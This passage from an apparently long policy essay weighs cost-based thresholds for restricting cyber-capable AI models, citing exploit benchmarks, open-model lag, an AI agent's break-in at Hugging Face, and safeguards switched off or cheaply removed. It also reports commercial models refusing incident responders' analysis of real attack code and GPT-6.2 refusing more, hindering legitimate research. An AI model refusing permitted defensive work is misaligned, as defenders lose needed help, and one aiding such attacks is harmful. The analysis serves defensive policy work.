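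Access to Mythos Preview also can't directly explain the whole increase. The firms' own staff account for only about a third of it, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outside researchers roughly tripled, though they didn't have the model. Many came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Public AI tools may have helped them, or the publicity may have attracted them. The eightfold rise in flaws found by staff is therefore better evidence for the value of access than the overall increase.

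The study provides little evidence on how much a restriction harms defenders who are left out. The Glasswing firms are among the world's largest software companies and can pay people to fix what they find, unlike most open-source maintainers. Others benefited somewhat because outside researchers moved to their code. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Chinese firms that make routers and phones had to rely on weaker models throughout, and users of those products had no say in it.

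Mosk found no sign that firms fixed reported flaws more slowly, but he could see only the flaws that they had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. Other partners must have found some of the 10,000, so the real backlog at these firms is smaller. Even so, this suggests that μ is much lower than the speed of the search would imply.

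Most importantly for the fourth premise, the study has no comparison in which attackers also had Mythos Preview. It supports the claim that selected defenders use a head start to find and fix more flaws, but it can't show how many attacks a general release would have caused or how long the restriction delayed would-be attackers.

### How far behind open models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones provides some evidence about that delay, since nobody can restrict access to open-weight models after their release. In July 2026 AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on company networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network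 result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and warns that neither result predicts how soon open models will match Mythos Preview.

A newer test later that month gives a first indication. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. One test was ExploitBench, which, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, measures whether a model can develop complete exploits for given flaws. The other was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. The Decoder reports these results:

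| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full exploits for 41 Chrome flaws | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten in April, so on this test an open model could occasionally do the same less than four months later. Kimi K3 was still far behind on Chrome exploits. By the autumn, GLM 5.3 was building working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, although it failed on Chrome. The lag varies by capability, so a developer would need the figure for the capability it wants to restrict.

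The lag also differs from an attacker's waiting time because it compares release dates. An attacker may need weeks to set up an open model, or may already have a stolen copy of a closed one. As a rough illustration, suppose that an equivalent open model arrives after exactly four months and attackers can use it immediately. With μ at 2 and a six-month window, the chance of a successful head start is 49%. If the open model takes seven months, the chance is 63%, because the window closes first. Commey's formula gives 42% for an average wait of 5.5 months, because it assumes that attackers may find a substitute on the first day. A guaranteed delay therefore helps defenders more than an uncertain one with the same average.

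Open models also weaken the assumption that opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for a restricted model. Companies rent out open models cheaply, and Epoch AI designed its experiment to imitate an attacker with few skills. A restriction may therefore delay such attackers by only months.

### The case for delay and the case for wider access

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue for delay. They model a developer that chooses when an attacker and a defender each get a new AI system, after which the two race over each flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to the flaw.

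To see why the extra steps matter, suppose each step except shipping has the same probability of success in each round, and shipping always takes one round.

| Who has the new model | Chance per step, attacker and defender | Average rounds until the exploit works | Average rounds until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 25% and 25% | 8 | 13 |
| Both sides | 50% and 50% | 4 | 7 |
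| Defender only | 25% and 50% | 8 | 7 |

When both sides have the new model, the defender is faster than before but still finishes after the attacker. The order changes only if the defender gets the model first. Landolt and colleagues conclude that equal improvements don't help defenders and can make them worse off, and that a period of exclusive access for defenders beats both immediate release and withholding the model from everyone. The earlier argument that better tools for both sides eventually favour defence relied on the assumption that defenders could fix a flaw as soon as they found it. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, defenders always need longer than attackers, which explains the apparent conflict.

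Their conclusion depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the window, which Commey doesn't assume. They also took their estimates of what AI models can do from a panel of language models instead of measuring it. The result held across the range of those estimates, but that range may not include the true values.

Zhuo and colleagues argue for giving defenders offensive tools because they consider AI-driven attacks inevitable. In their view, training a model to refuse offers little protection, since attackers who have the weights can cheaply undo it, and access controls fail when models leak or somebody builds an equivalent. They also argue that defenders who only look for flaws struggle to predict which ones attackers will use and in what combination, so defenders need agents that carry out whole attacks on the defenders' own systems.

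The argument is convincing for the period after an equivalent model becomes available, but it applies less to the months before, which are the only time a restriction is meant to gain. Zhuo and colleagues also don't propose releasing offensive agents publicly. They want to confine these agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. This is compatible with giving defenders a head start, provided that enough of them can take part.

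Defenders can lose the help of AI models when access is too narrow, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the response team wanted to use other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that this is one case with no controlled comparison. He suggests giving incident responders either a self-hosted model they have checked in advance or a way to lift a provider's restrictions for a particular incident.

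Admitting more defenders also raises the risk that an attacker gains access. If each organization has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its account to an attacker, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 1% with 13 organizations, 15% with 163 and 99% with 5,000. A developer that hosts the model can close a stolen account, so the harm may be brief, but an attacker might need only a day to find a useful flaw. Commey proposes tying the length of the restricted release to what the selected defenders achieve, such as tested patches and protected open-source components. He also proposes that developers support organizations that couldn't otherwise ship a fix, which would help them without giving each one an account.

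## Using cost as a release threshold

The fifth premise is that a measured gap of a stated size between attackers' and defenders' break-even values is a reason to restrict a model. None of the large AI developers whose thresholds are compared below had such a rule in January 2026. Google DeepMind defined a cyber threshold by the cost of attacks in February 2025 but had changed the wording by January 2026. Current thresholds describe what a model can do or what harm it could lead to, and developers have to judge for themselves when a model has reached them.

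### What the current thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and it must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

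Neither definition includes a price. OpenAI does consider cost when it decides which kinds of risk to track. One condition is that nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale or "for that cost" with older tools, such as those of 2021. A large enough fall in cost could therefore count as a new danger, but OpenAI doesn't say how large. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes the cyber risk as lower barriers to entry for attackers or a greater impact, but doesn't give a number for either.

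The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, compares the thresholds that six developers had in January 2026. Most concern help for attackers with little expertise, or attacks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, though Anthropic rewrote its policy a month later. Amazon counts only help that goes beyond other public research and tools, which is close to counterfactual uplift. One of Meta's thresholds comes closest to comparing attackers with defenders, but it compares their speed rather than their costs. A model reaches it by exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.

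The Forum admits that words like "significant" leave a lot to the developer's judgement and recommends basing decisions on several tests. Many of these tests produce pass rates. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

### The threshold that Google DeepMind changed

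Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had two cyber levels based on cost. A model reached one if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost at least tenfold. It reached the other if it drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organizations with weak security, for example by automating them. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

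The new wording, based on expected harm, is closer to what people worry about, since a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack does no harm if nobody wants to carry it out. But expected harm is much harder to measure than cost. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about risk thresholds in general.

Even the old threshold would have been hard to test, because it applied to the cost of the whole attack. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on the exploit and $40,000 on choosing the target, moving through its network and staying hidden. A model that makes the exploit free cuts the total to $40,000, a 2.5-fold fall. A tenfold fall would require the other steps to become cheaper too. The dollar figures for exploits in the smart contract studies don't cover those steps, so they could not establish a tenfold fall.

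*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, deals with this problem by breaking attacks into steps. The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded in over 20 countries. They grouped these into seven typical sequences of steps, looked for the steps where AI was most likely to cut the attacker's costs, and then built 50 test challenges. Under this framework, a model's success matters more on a step that is expensive for attackers than on one that was already cheap. Cost is useful here for choosing and interpreting tests, but the framework doesn't set a cost threshold for restricting a model.

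The result also depends on the baseline. If an attack costs $100,000 without AI, $12,000 with the best existing model and $10,000 with a new one, the new model cuts the cost by 90% compared with no AI, but by only 17% compared with the best existing model. Google uses both baselines. To decide whether a model has reached the level, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it then considers what other public models can do and how well their safeguards work.

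### The decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, largely because of its skill at developing exploits, which the Firefox experiment had shown. Anthropic's researchers also published prices, but they didn't give any price as the reason for the decision.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra was similar. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion, it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group. The definition of Critical doesn't mention cost, so no cost figure could have settled the rating by itself.

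OpenAI has since released more models with the same Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for security work on 5 November. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the model helped researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI first gave it to selected security companies and defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both are also rated Critical, but OpenAI offered them to ordinary subscribers and developers straight away.

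A Critical rating doesn't determine who gets a model. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 more likely to refuse risky security requests, which it acknowledges hinders some legitimate research. The new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work OpenAI permits. The thresholds may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

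### Three possible rules

A developer that wanted to use cost could choose among at least three rules. The numbers in them are only examples.

- Ratio rule: restrict the model if the defender's break-even value is more than five times the attacker's.
- Break-even rule: restrict the model if the attacker's break-even value for a named class of targets, here newly launched smart contracts, is below $25,000.
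- Relative-cost rule: restrict the model if the attacker's break-even value is at most half of what it is with the best other model available, meaning the one with the lowest break-even value.

A cost threshold can be tested on the six models in the A1 experiment. The table uses Gervais and Zhou's race between one attacker and one defender, with an incidence rate of 0.1% and a bounty of 10%. It gives the attacker's break-even value both with and without Gervais and Zhou's infrastructure cost of $3 per scan, in addition to the model's charges.

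| Model | Success rate | Attacker breaks even at, with infrastructure | Attacker breaks even at, model charges only | Defender-to-attacker ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.1% | $15,500 | $1,600 | 10 |
| o3-pro | 54.2% | $24,300 | $13,200 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | $28,500 | $4,500 | 10 |
| Qwen3 | 18.1% | $33,500 | $330 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | $37,100 | $1,200 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | $39,600 | $390 | 10 |

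In this race, the ratio is always one divided by the bounty fraction, whichever model is used, so no threshold separates the strong models from the weak ones. Under the ratio rule, a developer would restrict all six models if the threshold were five and release all six if it were 11.

With infrastructure included, the break-even rule separates the models, and a developer would restrict o3 and o3-pro and release the other four. With the model charges alone, all six break-even values fall below $25,000 and their order changes. Qwen3 then has the lowest value and o3-pro, the most successful model, has the highest, so a developer with a threshold of $10,000 would restrict every model except o3-pro.

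That has some justification, because an attacker can run a cheap model on far more contracts. But Qwen3 succeeded only a third as often as o3-pro, and a break-even value doesn't show how many flaws a model can find. Once an attacker has exploited the flaws that Qwen3 can find, further scans with it are worth little, however cheap they are.

No model in the table meets the relative-cost rule. With infrastructure included, o3 is the cheapest for an attacker, but o3-pro costs only 1.6 times as much. If o3 is already on sale, releasing o3-pro doesn't lower the attacker's break-even value. The relative-cost rule is the only one of the three that accounts for counterfactual uplift, although it doesn't count attacks that o3-pro can carry out and o3 can't.

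It also needs less information than the break-even rule, because the incidence rate cancels out as long as both models search the same targets.

### When the model stays the same

A developer that restricts a model wants to respond to what the model can do, but costs can change for other reasons. Suppose the best available model costs $10 per scan and finds half of the flaws, so an attacker breaks even at $40,000 in the same race. A new model also finds half but costs $6 per scan. The next table uses a break-even threshold of $20,000 and leaves the other two rules unchanged.

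| Change | Ratio | Attacker breaks even at | How much cheaper than the best available model | Rules under which the developer restricts the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $24,000 | 1.7 times | Ratio |
| The new model's price falls by a third | 10 | $16,000 | 2.5 times | All three |
| A better harness raises its success rate to 75% | 10 | $16,000 | 2.5 times | All three |
| Both models' prices fall by a third | 10 | $16,000 | 1.7 times | Ratio and break-even |
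| Bounties rise from 10% to 50% | 2 | $24,000 | 1.7 times | None |
| The new model finds every flaw at $12 per scan | 10 | $24,000 | 1.7 times | Ratio |

A price cut or a better harness can push a model past both the break-even and the relative-cost thresholds without any change to the model itself. That result may be correct, because attacks have become cheaper, but it means that testing a model once isn't enough. Someone other than the developer may build the harness. If it works equally well with every model, it can push a model past the break-even threshold but not the relative-cost threshold.

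The last row is more worrying because none of the three rules would lead to a different decision, even though most people would consider the model more dangerous. It finds twice as many flaws at twice the price per scan, so its break-even value is the same as before, but an attacker with enough money could now take twice as much.

Developers also set their own prices, so one that wanted to release a model could launch it at a high price and cut the price later. Subscriptions make costs even harder to calculate, because the price per token under a fixed monthly fee depends on how much the customer uses. An attacker on such a plan could pay far less than the list price.

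List prices can be a misleading guide to how much the cost of using a model has changed, as with GPT-6.2. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Infobae says is 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. The charge for text the model has already processed is now $0.40 per million tokens, apparently down 60% from $1. A long run with 100 million tokens of such text, two million of new input and one million of output would have cost $170 at the old prices and costs $96 at the new ones, a fall of 44%. The number of tokens needed for a task can also change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and Rojas reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

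The one possible use of the ratio rule is to compare ways of releasing the same model. Suppose a model's safeguards let through 10% of attackers' requests and 70% of defenders'. The attacker's cost rises tenfold and the defender's by about 43%, so the ratio of defender to attacker cost falls from 10 to about 1.4. If the safeguards blocked both sides equally often, the ratio would stay at 10. A developer could use this comparison to check whether its refusals raise attackers' costs more than defenders', but it would have to measure each side's costs separately, which Gervais and Zhou's race doesn't do.

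### What cost adds to a pass rate

Supporters of a cost rule can fairly reply that every capability test has its own tasks and scale, while dollars allow comparisons between models and over time. Cost also continues to fall after a model has reached 100% on a test, when the pass rate can't show further progress.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed to be secure, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but it took longer and cost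 more, so cost distinguishes the two models better than pass rate does.

OpenAI's test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine is another example. The last column of the table assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens per attempt, which may not be true.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Attempts in which it ran code of its own choosing | Cost per success, relative to GPT-6 Astra |
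|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 31.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 53.5% | 47% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 50.5% | 12% |

OpenAI rates all three as Critical. Sol has a slightly lower pass rate than the new Astra, but it would give an attacker almost four times as many exploits for the same money. Neither the rating nor the pass rate shows this difference, which matters to anyone worried about large numbers of attacks.

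But cost also has limits as a measure of scale. A company that would pay a $200,000 ransom is a profitable target at $168 per run even if only one run in 1,000 leads to a payment. A fall to $84 therefore changes little for companies of that size, but it matters more for small ones. If a dental practice would pay $2,000, the attacker needs about one run in 12 to succeed to break even at $168, and about one in 24 at $84. The attacker also needs people to negotiate the ransoms and launder the money, and those costs don't fall with the price of tokens.

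Cost per success also can't be calculated for a model that never succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so we can't say how many times cheaper GPT-6 Astra made the attack, but the pass rate shows the change clearly. Pass rates are more informative when models are starting to succeed at a task, and costs are more informative when they succeed nearly every time, so a developer should publish both.

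Governments don't seem to need a cost threshold before they react. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. According to Engadget, the centre also advised them to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

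### What a usable rule would have to specify

Of the three, the relative-cost rule seems the most promising. A version that a developer could actually apply might read like this:

> The developer limits a model to vetted users if its cost per working exploit is at most half that of the cheapest other model anyone can use. The test covers token contracts that are under six months old and hold at least $1,000. An exploit works if it makes a profit on a forked blockchain. The cost includes all runs, infrastructure and staff time at the prices on the test date. The developer treats the cost as halved unless the test shows with 95% confidence that it isn't, and repeats the test every three months and after every price cut.

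The rule names a class of targets because a model that can attack one class cheaply can be useless against another. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM 5.3 succeeded against Firefox but not Chrome. A developer would probably need separate thresholds for browsers, company networks and smart contracts, and a different kind of rule for attackers who don't want money.

The accounting method has to cover more than infrastructure. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success depends on the budget for each run, so each model should get the budget at which it does best. Each should also get the best harness available for it. Otherwise the difference in cost may reflect how much work the developer put into one of them. The rule should also specify whether the safeguards are on. AISI tested the OpenAI models with safeguards off, which is the right choice for open weights or a stolen copy. For a hosted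 model, the attacker's cost includes getting around the safeguards.

Whether a model crosses a cost threshold can depend entirely on how success is defined. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on V8 and Chrome. Infobae also describes an evaluation by Irregular in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. If only an attack on a fully protected target counts as success, the cost per success is still undefined.

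Statistical uncertainty is the hardest part. In Xiao and colleagues' search, both models found the same two flaws. With so few finds, one model could easily cost half as much as the other without the test detecting the difference. The draft rule requires proof that the cost hasn't halved, which the developer could hardly ever provide, so it would restrict almost every model. If the rule instead required proof that the cost had halved, the developer would release almost every model.

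To detect a true twofold difference four times out of five, a tester would need about 33 finds with each model. At $1,738 per find, that would cost about $57,000 per model, which a large developer can easily afford. But the test would require about 47,000 contracts, more than 16 times as many as Xiao and colleagues had after applying their filters.

The developer could use contracts with known flaws instead, because the incidence rate cancels out in a comparison of two models. It would measure each model's success rate on the flawed contracts and its cost per scan on ordinary ones, because attackers spend most of their money scanning those. SCONE-bench has 405 flawed contracts, which is more than enough. The main risk is that a newer model's training data describes the thefts, which would make the model look better than it is. The developer could avoid this by using only contracts exploited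 after both models were trained, but in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues had just 12 of these.

The date matters because costs change quickly. After a fall as steep as the one Xint measured, a result from the spring may be useless by the autumn. The developer should also be free to lift the restriction if a rival releases an equally cheap model, because the restricted model then no longer halves anybody's costs.

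Retesting helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model or close accounts when a better harness appears, but it can't recall open weights. Before publishing weights, it would have to estimate what an attack will cost after other people have spent a year or two improving the harness and removing the safeguards, and apply the threshold to that estimate.
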